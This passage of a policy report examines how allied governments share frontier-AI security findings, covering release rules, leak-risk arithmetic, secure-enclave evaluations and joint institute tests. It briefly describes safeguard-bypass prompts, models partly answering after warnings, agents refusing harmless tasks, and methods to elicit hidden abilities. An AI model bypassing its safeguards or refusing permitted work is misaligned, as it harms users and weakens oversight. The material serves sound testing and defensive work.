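After receiving the warning, the Dutch still face limits on how they can use it. Under the American system, nobody may take investigative, operational or legal action on originator-controlled information without the originator's permission, and a foreign government may use what it receives only for the stated purpose. If the request mentioned only the Dutch cybersecurity agency's own awareness, the agency would have to go back to the NSA before it instructed power companies or called the police. A careful liaison officer therefore includes the agency, the power companies and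 the police in the first request. The restriction makes sense because if every Dutch operator disconnected the same controller on the same night, the group would start to suspect that someone was reading its messages.

| Decision | Who makes it | Time allowed | Likely cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy level and markings | The analyst and the analyst's agency | No set limit | A cautious marking, which adds approvals later |
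| Passing on originator-controlled material | The agency that supplied it | Review within 3 days and an answer generally within 7; 24 hours if urgent | Several suppliers, each of which must agree |
| Release to a foreign government | A disclosure officer at the originating agency | 7 working days for routine requests | Passages that need higher approval or another country's consent |
| Tear-line | The originating agency | 7 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat to Americans or the United States | Finding words that are useful but hide the source |
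| Acting on the contents | The agency that supplied them | 24 hours if urgent | Uses or recipients missing from the first request |

These limits are loose, because an agency that misses one generally only has to explain why. An American official told Byman that foreign release "can be a day, it can be a month", depending largely on how many agencies had contributed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government put more analysts from different agencies in the same rooms to improve sharing at home. But every agency then had a say over what foreigners could see, and the strictest often prevailed. Hersman's proposed AI threat fusion centre would have the same problem unless it had its own authority to release what it produced.

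In an emergency, the head of an agency or a deputy can override the markings and warn a government that would not otherwise qualify. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* covers threats to allied lives and to "friendly foreign critical infrastructure", which would include the Dutch grid. The agency releases the minimum and tells the originator afterwards, within 24 hours if possible and within 30 days at most. But the harm must be likely to occur within the next 24 hours, and preparing for later harm does not qualify. Most AI warnings would fail this test. For example, a warning that a model able to attack hospitals will be on sale in three months would have to go through the ordinary release process.

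Reformers have mostly tried to change the default. Corbett and Danoy, former British and American intelligence officials, proposed in a 2022 paper for the Atlantic Council that Five Eyes staff working inside American agencies should be exempt from NOFORN. Byman would also lift the marking from most finished intelligence once someone has removed references to sources, and would release documents automatically if nobody had decided by a deadline, so that officials could not refuse a release simply by delaying. Automatic release suits a tear-line but is a poor fit for a developer's secrets, because the developer never agreed that a missed deadline should count as consent.

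### Three tiers for AI security institutes

Most of what an AI security institute holds is unclassified, so institutes need their own way to decide what to share. Lara Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* proposes one for the British and American institutes' dealings with the international network of institutes. Under this proposal, an institute asks whether the information includes a company's proprietary secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or increase risks to national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It decides less clear cases individually.

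| Tier | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Share by default ("no brainers") | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluations and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Case by case (the "gray area") | Early safety research; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed evaluation methods; test results, once the model is public |
| High trust only | Test results and model access before release; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; weights, private datasets and training secrets |

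The information that is safest to share is also the least useful in an emergency. A common definition of an incident helps institutes understand one another, but an ally with a vulnerable power grid needs the pre-release result or the breach report, and both are in the high-trust tier. The scheme is best used as a guide to choosing a forum. It shows that a large network is the wrong place for the most urgent material, but it doesn't specify which allies should get that material by other means. Information can also change tiers over time. A test result moves from "high trust" to "case by case" on the day the model goes on sale.

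Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that future work should split them. One hard case that shows why is a method for drawing out a dangerous ability that a model does not show in ordinary use. Detailed methods fall in the grey area because they would help more institutes run good tests, but would also help anyone who wanted the ability itself. If the institute sends only the score, an ally who then tests a similar model at home without the method may see a low score and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The institute should at least warn that ordinary testing underestimates this ability, and it could run the test for the ally or let the ally's staff watch. It should give the method itself only to teams secure enough to protect it.

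Suppose a developer finds a way past the safeguards of a competitor's model and tells an institute. The scheme would keep this from the network, because a leak would help people misuse the model. But withholding everything would leave allied governments relying on safeguards that don't work. The institute should first tell the competitor, which can repair the flaw. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a similar arrangement already in place with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the institute's specialists identify weaknesses together with the developer and help strengthen the safeguards. Allies need to know only which model is affected, how serious the flaw is and when to expect a repair. If the model is open, no repair can reach the copies already downloaded, so the details stay dangerous indefinitely and allies need the general warning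 even more.

The third difficulty arises when a company has supplied a test result under confidentiality terms. An official may be sure that an ally needs the result and still have no right to send it. Companies' public promises do not resolve this. One developer's safety framework commits it only to "aim to share" relevant findings with appropriate authorities, where appropriate and "subject to adequate confidentiality". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework at 50% on information sharing, largely because of such vague wording. A better approach could follow the intelligence rules, which let an originator approve recipients in advance so that nobody has to ask during a crisis. A testing agreement could likewise specify which allied institutes may see results, what they may use them for and what happens in an emergency. Companies might resist a long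 list of institutes, but they would probably accept a short one more readily than a disclosure they had not expected.

### How the number of recipients changes the risk

All these rules turn on a worry about leaks, which a simple model makes more precise. Suppose that a government gives a secret to n recipients and that each independently leaks it with probability p. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

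1 − (1 − p)^n

With an illustrative p of 2%, this is about 8% for four recipients (the number of partners the United States has in the Five Eyes) and about 42% for 27 recipients (the number of European Union members).

Sharing is worthwhile when it prevents more expected harm than a leak would cause. Suppose a leak would do 100 units of harm. Four of the 27 recipients have badly exposed systems, and each would use the report to prevent 5 units of harm. The other 23 would prevent half a unit each. Telling only the four prevents 20 units but adds about 8 units of expected harm from a leak, for a net benefit of about 12. Telling all 27 prevents 31.5 units but adds 42, for a net harm of more than 10.

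Suppose a tear-line version, which leaves out the method, cuts the harm of a leak from 100 units to 20 and preserves four fifths of the benefit. Telling all 27 then prevents about 25 units of harm and adds about 8 units of expected harm from leaks. The net gain is 17, more than the full report achieved with four readers. Other numbers would give other answers, but officials who argue only about who should receive a report overlook the choice of what it should contain.

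Leaks are not fully independent. If all the recipients store the secret on a shared network, one break-in exposes every copy. For a given p, the formula then overstates the chance of a leak. If the recipients always leaked together, the chance would stay at 2% regardless of their number. In practice p would probably rise, because a network holding so many countries' secrets is a more attractive target. The formula understates the danger if recipients quietly pass the secret on, because n is then larger than assumed.

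Some recipients are more likely to leak than others, and spies look for the weakest holder. If one of the four recipients had a 20% chance of leaking while the others stayed at 2%, the total risk of a leak would rise from 8% to about 25%. Byman quotes the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims as saying that the "least trusted" member generally determines the quality of an exchange, so large groups tend to trade vague reports. The originator can leak too, so a fair calculation counts only the risk that sharing adds. Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks in 2010 and Edward Snowden's in 2013 both came from inside the American system, and some of the information Snowden exposed had reportedly come from the other Five Eyes countries.

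Officials can also see the harm from sharing more easily than the benefits. A leak makes headlines and someone is held responsible, but nobody can count the attacks that an unsent warning would have prevented. As one former allied official told Byman, "It's hard to know what you don't know." This is a reason to suspect that governments share less than they should under the model, at least with close allies whose security is good.

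### Sharing a finding while keeping the secret

The simplest way to reduce the harm of a leak is to send only a rating. An institute can tell an ally that a model crosses an agreed danger threshold, and how confident the testers are, without revealing any test questions. This works only if both institutes define the threshold the same way, which makes the standards in Thurnherr's lowest tier more valuable than they first appear. A rival who sees a leaked rating still learns that the ability is achievable.

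Supervised access gives an ally more information. Its experts can read a report under the "disclosure" rule without keeping a copy, or question a model over a connection that the developer controls. Close contact helps them interpret what they see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily communication with the two institutes during critical phases, along with frequent technical discussions. However, the developer can usually see the questions sent over a connection it controls, so an intelligence agency would not want to type in what it knows about a terrorist group's plans.

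Visiting staff can learn a lot that is never written down, which is partly why joint tests by institutes work. But hosts often limit what visitors learn. Byman found that even Five Eyes officers posted to American agencies often had to sit in separate parts of the office. Hosts have some reason to be cautious, since a posting is also a chance to recruit a colleague as a spy.

A secure enclave is protected hardware that could, in principle, let a tester evaluate a developer's model without either side seeing the other's data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with its key. The hash is a short fingerprint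 that changes if anybody alters the program. Each party checks the signed hash against the program it has approved. Once both have confirmed the match, the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, sends out the agreed result and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the set-up in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic and the institute each ran a server holding its own material, and a third machine, with an Nvidia H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud, served as the enclave. Neither organisation used secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. A researcher wrote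 the test using dummy versions of the model and the data. The two organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it.

The test worked, and planning, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, computing and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants spent nearly all the time agreeing what to run, even though they were already on one call. Approval would surely take longer for an unreleased model and classified questions. Trask and colleagues also reported technical gaps. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide. A frontier model may need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about it. Participants also found the security checks hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The pilot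 showed that two organisations could agree on such a test and carry it out, but it could not show that they would trust the method with real secrets.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind allowed two double-blind tests of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an American research institute, used unpublished questions from the testing consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by governments.

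This is the most promising technical method for allies, because a foreign institute could use it to test an American model with questions drawn from its own secret intelligence. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, newer Nvidia chips run models in protected mode almost as fast as in ordinary use. The testers must still trust that the chip's manufacturer will not conspire with the owner of the computer, and in the August tests Google supplied both the model and the cloud. Flash-Lite was also a small model already on sale, so a leak would have harmed Google far less than the leak of an unreleased model. An enclave that blocks outgoing messages is awkward for tests in which a model needs to use the internet, and a government would have to approve the hardware before putting classified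 questions on it.

Cryptographic commitments solve the narrower problem of proving later what somebody knew earlier. Suppose that CAISI finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model in March but cannot share its report until the model's release in June. In March it combines the report with a long random number, computes a hash of the two and sends the hash to its allies, who can learn nothing about the report from it. In June CAISI hands over the report and the random number, and the allies compute the hash themselves. If it matches, they know that the report has not changed since March. This would help to settle a later dispute about whether a company or a government had withheld a warning. A commitment cannot show that the report was accurate or that CAISI had no second, more alarming report.

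Commitments and enclaves also depend on cryptography staying secure. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 extend to the signature methods that chips use to certify what software they are running, someone could forge an enclave's credentials, and allies would need replacement methods before sending the enclave anything secret.

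## The channels between allied governments

Once officials have approved a report for an ally, they can deliver it through the intelligence links of the Five Eyes, the network of AI security institutes, or an agreement between two countries. They could also use NATO, AUKUS, the G7 or the European Union, though these appear to have carried little information about frontier AI so far. None of these channels both handles secrets and reaches most of the allies that need to know. The Dutch power companies in the earlier example would be hard to reach, because the Netherlands is outside the Five Eyes and has no seat of its own in the institute network.

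### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes began with codebreaking. In March 1946 the British and American signals-intelligence boards signed what became the UKUSA agreement. Each side promised to share the intercepts, decryptions and translations it produced from foreign communications, and could withhold something only if the other agreed. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Legislatures never ratified the agreement and no court can enforce it. It has lasted because each member gets more intelligence from the exchange than it could collect alone.

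The agreement covers intercepted foreign communications, such as a message in which hackers discuss a stolen AI model, but not a test report from a company in San Francisco. American officials can still send the report over the same secure networks, which carry material up to Top Secret, but doing so is optional and subject to the release rules.

The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 are the clearest public example of governments sharing news about AI through this classified route. Britain presumably received enough detail to judge the main discovery for itself, since its cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid. It is unclear whether Australia, Canada and New Zealand received as much.

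Most of what the Five Eyes have said publicly about AI is far more general. Six officials, two from the United States and one from each of the other members, signed the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) on 22 June. They expected frontier models to transform both cyber attack and defence, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urged company boards and executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported equipment, restrict who can log in and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

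The statement names no model, attacker or test result, but officials gave reporters some of the missing background. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, they linked the urgency to Chinese and Japanese models that had improved faster than intelligence agencies expected. One example was a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that switches between other developers' public models. The company said the system could match Mythos. Because the public statement left out such details, it worked much like a tear-line, and a hospital in Rotterdam could follow its advice as easily as one in Manchester.

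The interior and security ministers of the same five countries also meet, separately from the intelligence agencies. They met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. According to the communiqué in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they discussed the security implications of AI models and the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". They also "shared lessons" from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through how they would handle an imagined emergency.

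Neither passage obliges any member to tell the others about a dangerous model or an incident. The ministers' firm commitment on AI was to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models". The communiqué's wording is stronger on online fraud, where it reports that the five countries "are sharing information". It does not include a common list of worrying AI characteristics, but the discussion in Sydney could matter later if the five governments agree on one. An official in Canberra would then know which findings to send to Ottawa without waiting for a request.

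The Five Eyes network is poorly suited to sharing information with the people who run hospitals and power stations, because most of them have no security clearance. Sharing information through the network also doesn't override a developer's confidentiality terms. An intelligence agency that receives a technical finding about a model may need its country's AI security institute to help interpret it, and the institute can help only if some of its staff are cleared to read secret reports.

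### The network of AI security institutes

The institutes have a younger and more open network. It grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country missing. A statement of intent creates no legal duty, so each institute chooses what to share, within the limits of its own law and contracts.

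In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name describes the work fairly well, since members compare ways of testing models and try to agree on good practice. The American institute hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and CAISI (2026) said afterwards that in the network it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

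The network, NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice document when members met in Seoul in July 2026. It wrote the document mainly for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The document covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

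A related paper published by the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold insights into getting past safeguards and datasets on hacking or on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Publishing this material could help people misuse AI, and could also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on the questions. Under Thurnherr's scheme, an institute would withhold most of this material from the other institutes too.

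### What the joint tests found

The network's most substantial work is a series of three joint tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual test that followed. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

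| Test | Participants | Models | Languages | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from others | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one part of the test | Public question sets on school mathematics, reading and multilingual ability |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore (lead), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards |
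| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine, with Singapore and the United Kingdom leading | Two anonymised models for fraud and data leaks, two others for hacking | 9 for fraud and data leaks | About 1,500 tasks on fraud and data leaks; two public sets of hacking challenges |

The pilot showed how easily two institutes can get different results from the same model. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the British and American teams measured 94.8% and 96.4%. The three teams then exchanged code and logs, and found that their programs differed in how they extracted the model's answers from its text and in how much they let it reason. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

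The gap was wider on reading comprehension, where the American team scored the model at 82.7 on a standard accuracy measure, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. If the three governments had agreed to treat any score above 80 as a danger sign, only the United States would have raised the alarm. A score sent without its test settings could mislead allies in the same way during an emergency, so the sender needs to include them.

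In the multilingual test, Vij and colleagues found that safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. This was true of Japanese and Mandarin as well as languages with less training data, such as Swahili. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to bypass them and strongest at protecting intellectual property. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful answer anyway. An English test could miss these failures, so it is useful to have Swahili and Malay speakers check the answers. The testers ran most prompts only once and had few reviewers for each language, so the small differences between languages are uncertain.

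Agents did much worse than models had in the earlier conversational test, where the highest rates reached about 99%. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, agents passed only about 40% of the English tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other.

The low pass rates overstate the danger somewhat. Seah and colleagues counted a model as failing if it even partly carried out a harmful request, refused a harmless one, or could not work the tools, so some failures came from excess caution or incompetence. The tools were also simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

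The institutes used other AI models to grade the agents and compared the grades with those of human reviewers. The two grading models' results differed from the reviewers' on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages the models were too lenient. An institute that wants to check an ally's alarming report overnight would like to automate the grading, but this evidence suggests it still needs people who know the language and can read what the agent did.

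In the hacking strand, British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on public hacking challenges, and faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks by another route, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. Doubling the limit on the text a model could produce on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), led to almost no extra successes, though the teams warned that a more capable model might make better use of the higher limit.

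These exercises have made it easier for institutes to understand one another's results, which will help when the results are urgent, but they involved sharing little sensitive information. The pilot and the multilingual test used models that anyone could download, and the agent test drew mainly on public benchmarks. Seah and colleagues state that test results and model capabilities were not their main focus. The United States helped to lead the pilot but is not among the listed participants in the two larger tests, although American companies develop most frontier models. The network has shown that its ten members can agree on how to test a model, but it has not yet shown publicly that one member can warn the others about a dangerous unreleased model.

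### Agreements between two governments

Two institutes can share more than ten can, because each knows who will read the information and a developer has to approve only one foreign recipient. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* contains the oldest agreement between two institutes, a memorandum that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024. The institutes said they intended to develop a common approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research and explore staff exchanges.

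They also intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", as a minister told the British Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The word "contracts" matters most for sensitive material because it leaves developers' confidentiality terms in force.

A second memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, focused more on measurement and standards. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom calls for the two institutes to work towards "best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models". Metrology is the science of measurement. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK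 Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says the memorandum gives little detail and does not commit either government to change its policies or laws.

In practice, the two institutes' work with the same developers has mattered more than either text, but that work is fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By October, the White House was reportedly reversing its position.

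Britain's agreement with Canada is more explicit about sensitive information. The two governments renewed their May 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the terms. The institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The governments will also improve information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They have agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but have not committed to either.

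This division of labour makes sense. Testers in London and Ottawa can discuss methods on an ordinary call, and if one of them learns of a theft or a dangerous capability, the report can go over a network that already protects secrets, so neither government has to build anything new. The announcement leaves the details open, including what counts as sensitive, who decides, and whether a tester without a clearance would see a warning that arrived through intelligence channels. If a subject is identified as sensitive too late, an official may have to stop a conversation just as it becomes useful.

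The model also works only for countries that are already in the Five Eyes. The Japanese and South Korean institutes work together and held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty researchers and engineers took part, and the Korean side presented its methods for attacking models that handle images as well as text, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). To add a secret channel, the two countries would have to use a separate military agreement or negotiate a new one.

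Smaller groups also give institutes useful practice. After the network's agent test, Singapore's institute and a partner tested how agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that both sides learned about running joint tests as well as about the models. Two teams that have already argued over how to grade an answer will probably spend less time on it in an emergency.

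### NATO, AUKUS, the G7 and the EU

NATO has many of the secure systems that the institute network lacks. Its 32 members, which include Germany, the Netherlands and most other EU countries, have common classification levels, up to Cosmic Top Secret, and rules for protecting one another's documents. But NATO's published AI strategy, revised in 2024, mainly concerns the armed forces' use of AI, and there is little public sign that members use the alliance to share test results or incident reports from commercial developers.

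NATO's size is also a drawback, because a report that the United States releases to the whole alliance goes to 31 other governments. At the illustrative leak rate of 2% for each recipient, the chance of at least one leak would be about 47%. NATO would therefore be better suited to sharing a tear-line about an attack on several members than a developer's unreleased test results.

AUKUS is a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, formed in 2021. Its best-known project is a fleet of nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, but the partners also develop military technology together, including common AI algorithms that help patrol aircraft find submarines. Since 2024 an exemption from American arms-export rules has let them exchange many defence technologies without a separate licence. The exemption helps when the AI belongs to their own armed forces, but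 it does not settle what they may learn about a commercial model. All three can already share secret reports without AUKUS, through the Five Eyes.

The G7 includes Japan, Germany, France and Italy alongside the United States, Britain and Canada, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no formal powers and mainly coordinates policy, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) explains. Its strength is access to leaders, and at the June 2026 summit in Evian, France, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on access to frontier models and on threats to national security, according to the G7 Research Group (2026).

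At the summit, G7 leaders asked the group's cyber experts to "enhance information sharing", "as appropriate", in light of developments in frontier AI (*Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, 2026). The request appears in a passage on finance, and the expert group works on cyber threats to the financial system. A warning that a new model could attack banks would fit that remit, but one about biological weapons would need to go elsewhere. The leaders also encouraged dialogue between cybersecurity agencies, but they did not create a common reporting system or set a deadline for reports.

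Leaders in Evian also discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models, according to unnamed sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had shut off two of its models after the US government barred foreigners from using them. With such access, allies would need to be told less, because a Japanese or German institute could test the models itself. They would still need to be told what testing cannot reveal, such as a theft from the developer or the date of the next release.

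The EU is the only one of these groups with its own law on AI incidents. Its AI Office receives developers' reports and also has technical experience. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), it was one of three teams that ran the hacking evaluations in the network's agent test. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a German or Dutch intelligence agency decides for itself whether to share what it knows with the EU. Since 2007, an agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's classified information has allowed them to exchange secrets, but it does not require them to.

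### Allies outside the Five Eyes

Japan and South Korea each have an institute in the network and a military alliance with the United States. They also have agreements on protecting classified military information with the United States and, since 2016, with each other. The three governments could use these agreements to share an intelligence report about a Chinese military AI programme. But the agreements are poorly suited to sharing a commercial developer's test result, which is usually neither military nor classified.

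Japan closed part of this gap in May 2025, when a law took effect that created security clearances for people who handle sensitive information about the economy and infrastructure, including staff of private companies. American officials now know better who in Japan could read a secret warning about, for example, a power grid, but they still have no standing duty to send one.

Among EU members, France has its own institute and its own seat in the network, while Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Poland are represented through the EU. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, after a public debate about whether attackers might use Mythos against the country's banks. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) noted that the government had yet to settle the institute's mandate, its relationship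 with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. Until the government settles these questions, an American official with an urgent finding would probably call the BSI, Germany's existing cybersecurity agency.

Allies outside the Five Eyes usually have to rely on direct contact between agencies. The NSA works with many of their intelligence services individually, and a Dutch or Japanese agency with something valuable to offer can get a lot in return. But under these arrangements, Washington warns the allies it has the best relationships with first, when it ought to start with those whose systems are most exposed.

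### Which channel can carry what

The table matches each kind of information to the most suitable existing channel. It assumes that the originator has agreed to release the information.

| Kind of information | Most suitable channel | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test methods, and results for released models | Institute network | Details that would help someone build a weapon or hack a system |
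| Test results for unreleased models | Two institutes with an agreement, if the developer consents | Most allies have no such agreement with the American institute |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | The developer and one or two trusted institutes | Other allies may hear only after a repair, or never |
| Security breaches, including theft of weights | Five Eyes cyber agencies for full details; a tear-line for other allies | Engineers without clearances; EU members and Japan get less detail |
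| Incidents of harm or near-harm | The AI Office within the EU; direct contact between institutes or cyber agencies elsewhere | No common deadline or definition outside the EU |
| Planned releases | Direct notice from the developer | No standing channel between governments |
| Model weights and training methods | None; allies can test through a controlled connection or a secure enclave | Access depends on the developer and its home government |
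| Intelligence on foreign programmes and attackers | Five Eyes; agreements on classified information for Japan, South Korea and NATO members | AI security institutes whose staff lack clearances |
| General warnings and advice | Public statements by cyber agencies; the G7 for risks to banks | Too vague to show which systems to protect first |

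## Why sharing between allies breaks down

Each of these channels works only if whoever holds the information is willing to share it. Between June and October 2026, the US government repeatedly limited what allies could learn about frontier AI, or reportedly asked companies to do so. It later reversed two of its decisions. Officials and companies have confirmed some of this on the record. The rest comes from reporters' anonymous sources, and the White House disputes part of it.

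### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the general public. Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards, for organisations Anthropic had invited to find and repair flaws under Project Glasswing. Three days after the release, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred any foreign national from using them, "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because such a broad order made selective blocking impractical, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explained in *Who pulls the plug* (2026).

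A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The reason for the letter is harder to establish. Anthropic said it gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the problem narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Outsiders could not check this because they had only the company's description of the evidence.

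The directive treated an allied government's testers like any other foreigners. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but under the terms that Anthropic described, the institute's British staff could no longer use the model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* noted that companies in Britain and Europe that had started to build Fable into their work probably had to return to older models. Defenders lost their best tool, though Anthropic's other, weaker models stayed available.

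Access returned in stages, with Americans first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The German broadcaster DW described them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* pointed out that the Commerce Department can still restrict access again whenever it sees fit.

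The administration presented the episode as a success. A Commerce spokesman told Wingrove and Metz that the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Many allies took a different lesson from it. European politicians had worried that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American AI, and Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) said the order confirmed some of their worst fears. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the episode as a wake-up call and urged European states to control their dependence on foreign technology. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington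 to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The models were unavailable for only 18 days, but any ally that relies on an American model for its defences now has to plan for losing it without notice.

### Unpublished assessments and lists of approved partners

On the day of Fable's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out President Trump's order of 2 June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper's unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". The sources expected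 CAISI to keep testing models and working with other American agencies.

Public reports are especially useful to allies, who can read them without anyone's approval. If CAISI stops publishing, an official in Warsaw who could once have downloaded a report will have to ask for it, and may not even know it exists. The administration was reportedly worried that people would misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some test details would help them do so. It makes sense to remove those details, but the risk of misuse is a poor reason to withhold a whole assessment, especially when anyone can already download the model.

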